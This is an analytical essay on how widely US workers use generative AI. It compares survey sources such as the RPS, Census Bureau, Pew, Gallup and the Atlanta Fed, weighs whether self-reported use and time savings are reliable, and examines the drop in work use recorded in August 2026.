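By 2026 Bick, Blandin, Deming and Tyler Schumacher, also of Vanderbilt, were calling adoption "widespread but shallow", a description both sides could accept. For their paper *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, they questioned nearly 14,000 workers in four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026. Each respondent saw the ten most important tasks for their occupation, according to the government-sponsored database O\*NET, and marked the ones they did and the ones for which they regularly used generative AI.

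| Share of workers using generative AI | Occupations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | More than 80% | More than 40% |
| Above 50% | About 40% | 2.8% |
| Above 70% | About 16% | None |

Eighty-seven percent of computer and information research scientists and 80 percent of chief executives used generative AI, compared with 8 percent of receptionists and 5 percent of animal caretakers. Reading documents to gather technical information had the highest rate of any task, at 61 percent. No one reported using AI to drive trucks or collect biological specimens from patients, though some tasks had as few as 20 responses. "Shallow" here means that many people who do a task don't use AI for it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were concerned with how much time people spend using it.

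Many forecasters start from exposure scores, which predict the tasks AI could help with. Acemoglu's 4.6 percent comes from expert assessments of this kind. Bick and colleagues found that such scores explain 7 to 44 percent of the variation in actual use across tasks, depending on the score. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), their Equitable Growth column on the paper, gives the example of medical secretaries and administrative assistants. One score predicted a usage rate of 61 percent for them, but only 17 percent used generative AI, perhaps because they handle confidential records. A forecast based on exposure could still get the total gains about right while assigning them to the wrong jobs.

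Chat logs are another common source. *Working with AI* (2025), for example, sorts conversations with Microsoft's Copilot into O\*NET activities. A program that sorts chats usually has no information about the user's occupation, so a lawyer polishing a contract may look like an editor. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations are labeled "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4 percent of workers are in jobs where O\*NET lists that task. Chat logs also contain no data on people who don't use AI.

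Bick and colleagues propose a formula that uses their new data directly. For each task, a forecaster multiplies three numbers: the task's share of all work, the share of workers who use generative AI for it, and the productivity gain for those workers. The forecaster then adds up the results across tasks. The survey supplies estimates of the two shares. The productivity gain still has to come from experiments or from workers' own reports of time saved, so it remains the weakest number, as it was in the 2024 calculation.

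Under the same formula, the total could grow if more people used AI, AI improved, or work shifted toward tasks where it helps most. The authors expect much of the growth in use to come from learning. The task itself explains only 11 percent of the variation in who uses generative AI for it. Adding consistent differences between individuals raises this to 44 percent, and age, sex, race and education account for little of the increase. Among people who use generative AI for at least one task, those who were already using it six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users.

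Early users may simply be keener, so the authors ran a further test. They predicted how much each worker would use AI on all but one of their tasks, based on how often other people use it for those tasks. When predicted use is ten points higher, use on the remaining task is five to seven points higher. This supports the idea that people who learn to use AI for one task go on to use it for others.

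The test assumes, however, that keen users don't choose jobs whose tasks suit AI. The authors could control well only for broad groups of occupations, so the result would be weaker if keen users tended to choose programming over technical support. If the authors are right about learning, use will keep deepening as people learn, even if the technology stops improving, and its pace will depend on how quickly they learn.

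## Can the self-reports be trusted, and did adoption keep rising?

Every figure in the RPS is self-reported. Nobody checks whether a respondent who reports using generative AI every workday really does, or whether it saved them the two hours they claim. Respondents could be wrong about either, and they could also differ from the wider population.

### Who answers online surveys

Paid online panels may attract people who are quick to try new software, a concern Bick and colleagues raised themselves. They drop anyone who finishes in under half the typical time or won't promise to answer thoughtfully, and Qualtrics staff remove another 1 to 3 percent of responses that look suspicious. These checks catch careless respondents, but they don't correct for having too many early adopters in the panel. More reassuringly, the RPS matches government surveys on job tenure and work from home, which Bick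 and colleagues did not use to select the sample.

In December 2024 they asked a different online panel the same questions through the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes. In that panel, 40.7 percent of adults used generative AI, compared with 39.6 percent in the RPS, and 27.1 percent of workers used it for their jobs, compared with 26.5 percent. The two surveys differed more on daily use at work. In the second panel, 6.6 percent of workers used it every workday, compared with 9.0 percent in the RPS, a gap too large to attribute to chance in samples of several thousand.

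Results from two online panels can match closely even if the panels share a bias or the surveys share a flawed question. Both surveys first asked whether respondents had heard of generative AI. The economists later blamed this filter for lowering their estimate of adoption by about five percentage points, a problem that the close match between the panels had not revealed.

Pew's survey of February 2024 is a better check, because Pew drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. It found that 27 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT. In the RPS later that year, 29 percent said they used it. The comparison is loose, since the questions differ and use was growing. Correcting for the filter would also raise the RPS figure to about 33 percent. Still, if the RPS panel were full of enthusiasts, the gap should have been much wider.

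The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) describes a March household survey in which 55 percent of workers had used AI for at least one of eleven tasks. Of those, 70 percent had used it in the past week, or about 38 percent of all workers. The RPS figure for May was 39 percent. The Census Bureau defined AI more broadly than the RPS did, with voice recognition among its examples, so the close match may be partly luck.

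Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports a March survey of 2,021 adults on a panel that the polling firm Ipsos recruits from a sample of addresses. Half had used AI in the past week. In the RPS of 2024, about four in five adopters had used it in the past week. If the same proportion of adopters did so in early 2026, weekly users would make up between 47 and 50 percent of adults. The RPS's online panel may still exaggerate adoption, but probably by no more than a few points.

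### Light use

A worker who once asked ChatGPT to fix an email can truthfully say yes to the RPS question. In the Federal Reserve Board note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) points out that such accessible, general-purpose tools make it hard to separate incidental from meaningful use at work.

Pollsters who set a higher bar get lower numbers. Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job* reports that 21 percent of workers in September 2025 did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16 percent about a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* covers a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees from February 2026, in which 28 percent used AI daily or weekly. The results line up roughly by how much use each question requires:

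| Survey | Date | What counts as use | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | September 2025 | At least some work done with AI | 21% |
| Gallup | February 2026 | Daily or weekly use | 28% |
| Census Bureau | March 2026 | Any use in the past week | about 38% |
| RPS | May 2026 | Any use in the past week | 39% |
| RPS | May 2026 | Any use for the job | 45% |
| Gallup | February 2026 | Any use over a year | 50% |
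| Census Bureau | March 2026 | Any use for one of eleven tasks | 55% |

The estimates differ partly because the surveys used different dates and definitions of AI, but probably mostly because they set different thresholds for how much use counts. In Pew's survey, 65 percent of workers said they used AI not much or not at all, a category that groups light weekly users with people who have never tried it. The May 2026 RPS asked whether people had used generative AI in the previous week, so it also counts occasional users who happened to need it that week. Gallup's regular users are a smaller group.

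Answers to the RPS's follow-up questions on frequency show that an influx of occasional users did not cause the growth. About 85 percent of those who used generative AI for work in August 2024 had done so in the previous week, and 87 percent had in May 2026. Daily use at work reached 12 percent of workers in November 2025. Allen notes that this share had grown by about a third in a year, a rate similar to that for use of any kind.

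Records of what people typed would test the self-reports better than another survey would. Bick and colleagues compared their survey data on work tasks with published chat logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, and found no correlation above 0.4 between any two of the four sources. The ten most common tasks made up 46 to 61 percent of use in the logs but only 22 percent in the survey. The logs differ from one another as much as from the survey, so they can't yet show whether respondents describe their use accurately.

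### Time saved in an imagined week

The time savings are the least reliable of the self-reports, because the RPS asks users to imagine the past week without generative AI. They can only guess how long their work would have taken.

The guess could be wrong in either direction. Someone who asks a chatbot for twenty slogans would probably have written only three by hand, so counting the time needed to write all twenty overstates the saving. People may also forget the minutes they spent correcting a draft, or never learn that a colleague had to correct it. But a person who has used AI for two years may understate the saving because they no longer remember how slow a task used to be.

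Even sources friendly to the data add caveats. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, calls the measurements "inherently approximate". The commentator Dror Poleg, who charts the same series, treats it as "something to watch rather than settled evidence either way".

The U.S. Census Bureau asked almost the same question in March 2026. Thirty percent of those who had used AI at work in the past week said it saved them three hours or more, compared with 40 percent in the RPS of November 2024. The Census Bureau's broader definition of AI may explain some of the difference. Even identical results would not show that the reported time savings are accurate, because both surveys rely on respondents' own estimates.

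The Census question let people say that AI had not helped. Ten percent said it saved no time, and 3 percent said it made their work take longer. The RPS answers start at "less than 1 additional hour", so these people have no answer that clearly fits. The effect on the average is probably small. If 13 percent of users were each credited with half an hour they hadn't saved, the average of 2.2 hours would be about 3 percent too high.

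A proper test would time people doing the same work with and without AI, then ask them how much time they thought they saved. By themselves, the reported savings are better evidence that users find the tools helpful than of exactly how many hours they save.

### Why surveys of firms give other numbers

The RPS differs much more from surveys of businesses. Crane, Green and Soto (2025), in *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, reviewed 16 surveys and found adoption rates from 5 to about 40 percent among firms and from 20 to 40 percent among workers. Every survey with data over time showed rapid growth.

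Allen updates the comparison to the end of 2025 with three surveys. In the Census Bureau's BTOS, 18 percent of firms used AI. In the RPS, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions senior executives, firms that used AI employed 78 percent of the workforce, and firms that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, employed 54 percent.

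These figures measure different things. A company with 10,000 employees counts once in the BTOS but 10,000 times in the Atlanta Fed's estimate. That matters because firms with at least 250 employees use AI the most and employ 56 percent of workers, though they are only 0.9 percent of all firms. The 78 percent also includes employees of such firms who have never used a chatbot.

Allen thinks these differences in sampling and in what each survey counts are probably the main reason for the gaps. But firm size alone seems to explain little. Governor Barr cited figures showing that about 30 percent of large firms in the BTOS used AI in December 2025. If that rate applied to the 56 percent of workers at large firms and 17 percent applied to everyone else, about 24 percent of the workforce would be at firms using AI, still 54 points below the executives' answer. The very largest employers may have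 much higher rates than other large firms, but wording and the choice of respondent must matter a good deal too.

The wording of a survey question certainly affects the adoption rate it produces. Until November 2025, the BTOS asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which a manager could easily take to exclude marketing or bookkeeping. The Census Bureau then changed this to "any of its business functions", and the adoption rate went from about 10 percent to 17 percent. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), a St. Louis Fed post by Bick, Blandin, Deming and two co-authors, subtitled "How You Ask Matters", treats the jump as the clearest evidence that the gap between worker and firm adoption is "mostly illusory".

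The post's own numbers support a weaker conclusion. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. The authors applied that ratio to the old BTOS rate and predicted that 34 percent of American firms used AI for some purpose in early 2025, and 45 percent by October. When asked the new question, 17 percent of firms reported using it. The authors suggest that managers would report more AI use if the BTOS named specific technologies, as the European survey does, and firms have reported higher rates in special editions of the BTOS with longer lists. This is plausible, but the change in wording alone closed only seven points of a gap of about thirty.

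Managers also seem to have a stricter idea of what it means for a business to use AI. If 40 percent of workers use generative AI and are spread evenly across firms, a firm with five workers has a 92 percent chance of employing at least one user. Users cluster in certain industries, but not enough to lower that chance to 17 percent. Allen suspects that BTOS respondents still have more substantial use in mind, partly because the survey's original questions were about that kind of use.

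The choice of respondent can change the answer as well. In the workforce survey quoted in HumanProgress' *Organizational AI Adoption Increases Significantly*, 47 percent of employees said in the second quarter of 2026 that their organization had integrated AI tools. Half a year earlier, executives' answers had implied that 78 percent of the workforce was at firms that used AI. Some employees won't know what other departments use, and "integrated" is a higher bar than "used". Executives may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, a form of social desirability bias. Workers could once have had a reason to hide their use, when many companies still worried about the security of these tools. If workers have since become more willing to admit to using AI, some of the growth in the RPS comes from more honest answers, though no one has measured how much.

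Despite these differences, AI use is most common in finance and professional services in both the BTOS and the RPS. In the BTOS, about 30 percent of finance firms and 33 percent of professional services firms use AI. In the RPS, about 63 and 62 percent of workers in those industries do. Allen concludes that the RPS is the best source for the share of workers who use generative AI, the BTOS for the share of businesses, and the Atlanta Fed's survey for an upper limit on how many workers have access. This division is sound, but it is based on what each survey counts and doesn't show that the reported time savings are accurate.

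### The waves after 2024

The RPS has asked about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. The overall rates below come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), and the time savings come from their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026). The work rates come from the Bick and colleagues series cited earlier, and the last row comes from Harvard University's tracker.

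| Wave | Adults using it at all | Workers using it for their job | Share of all work hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% | not asked |
| November 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| February 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% | 1.6% |
| May 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% | 1.8% |
| August 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% | 1.7% |
| November 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% | 2.0% |
| February 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% | 2.2% |
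| May 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% | 2.2% |
| August 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% | 2.1% |

In their November 2025 update, Bick and colleagues put the August 2025 adoption rate at 54.6 percent, ten percentage points higher than a year before. Use at work then grew even faster, and by May 2026 people were using generative AI for 6.3 percent of all work hours, up from 4.1 percent early in the series.

One survey casts doubt on part of this rise. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues surveyed 25,146 people in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026), repeating several RPS questions word for word. They found adoption levels similar to those in the RPS, with about 30 percent of workers using generative AI in early 2025 and a share in the mid-to-high 30s at the end of the year. But adoption in their data leveled off in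 late 2025, when it was rising fastest in the RPS. They note that Google searches for ChatGPT and Gemini fell at about the same time.

Their sample includes people over 65, which may lower the level of adoption but wouldn't obviously flatten the trend. Other evidence suggests that adoption kept growing, at least until spring. In Gallup's surveys, the share of daily and weekly users reached a record in February 2026, and the share of employees who said their organization had integrated AI rose from 41 to 47 percent in the following quarter. Growth among firms was slower. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts the BTOS rate between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026.

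### The fall in August 2026

Between May and August 2026 the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs fell by 4.7 points, which wiped out the gains since November. Samples vary by chance, so the size of the fall has to be set against its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The four waves up to May 2026 had about 3,480 workers each. If August had as many, the standard error of the change is

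$$\sqrt{\frac{0.452 \times 0.548}{3480} + \frac{0.405 \times 0.595}{3480}} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 points. The fall is about four times as large, and in simple random samples a change of that size would turn up by chance less than once in ten thousand comparisons. The RPS is not a simple random sample, and weighting makes its estimates noisier. But weighting would have to double the standard error to make the fall even borderline. The earlier waves don't look that noisy, since work use rose by between 1.7 and 3.4 points in each of the six quarters before the fall.

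Summer holidays are not a convincing explanation either, because work use rose between May and August 2025. Wilkins's *Enterprise, Disengage* reported that AI use in the BTOS did fall that summer among firms with more than 250 employees, from nearly 14 percent in June to under 12 percent in August. But the BTOS rate for all firms reached about 10 percent by late 2025, a new high under the old wording.

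Overall use of generative AI fell by only one percentage point, which chance could easily explain. Use at work fell by 4.7 points among workers, which equals about 3.5 points of all adults. Most of those who stopped using it at work must therefore have kept using it elsewhere, unless new users replaced them.

The other measures make the fall harder to interpret. The share of work hours spent using AI fell from 6.3 to 5.3 percent, or by about 16 percent, while the number of users fell by about 10 percent. If mainly light users had stopped, hours should have fallen by less than the number of users. Reported time savings, however, hardly changed. A real decline in AI use at work should have reduced all three, so a change in who answered the survey, or in how they understood the questions, seems at least as likely.

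Harvard University's tracker does not explain the fall or mention any change in method. Its "3x" comparison with the PC still uses a work adoption rate of about 44 percent, which is higher than the August survey found. In a September column, Bick and colleagues wrote that adoption "keeps climbing", but their figures ended in May. In October, Chalfant (2026) reported in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* that 28 percent of employees use AI at least weekly, the same share as in Gallup's February poll. Chalfant's figure comes from a two-year study that Gallup helped run, so it is weak evidence about the summer.

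Estimates of the recent pace of adoption depend heavily on whether the latest published wave, from August 2026, is reliable. Use at work grew by 10.1 points from May 2025 to May 2026, but by 3.1 points from August 2025 to August 2026, less than the 4.1 points of the year before.
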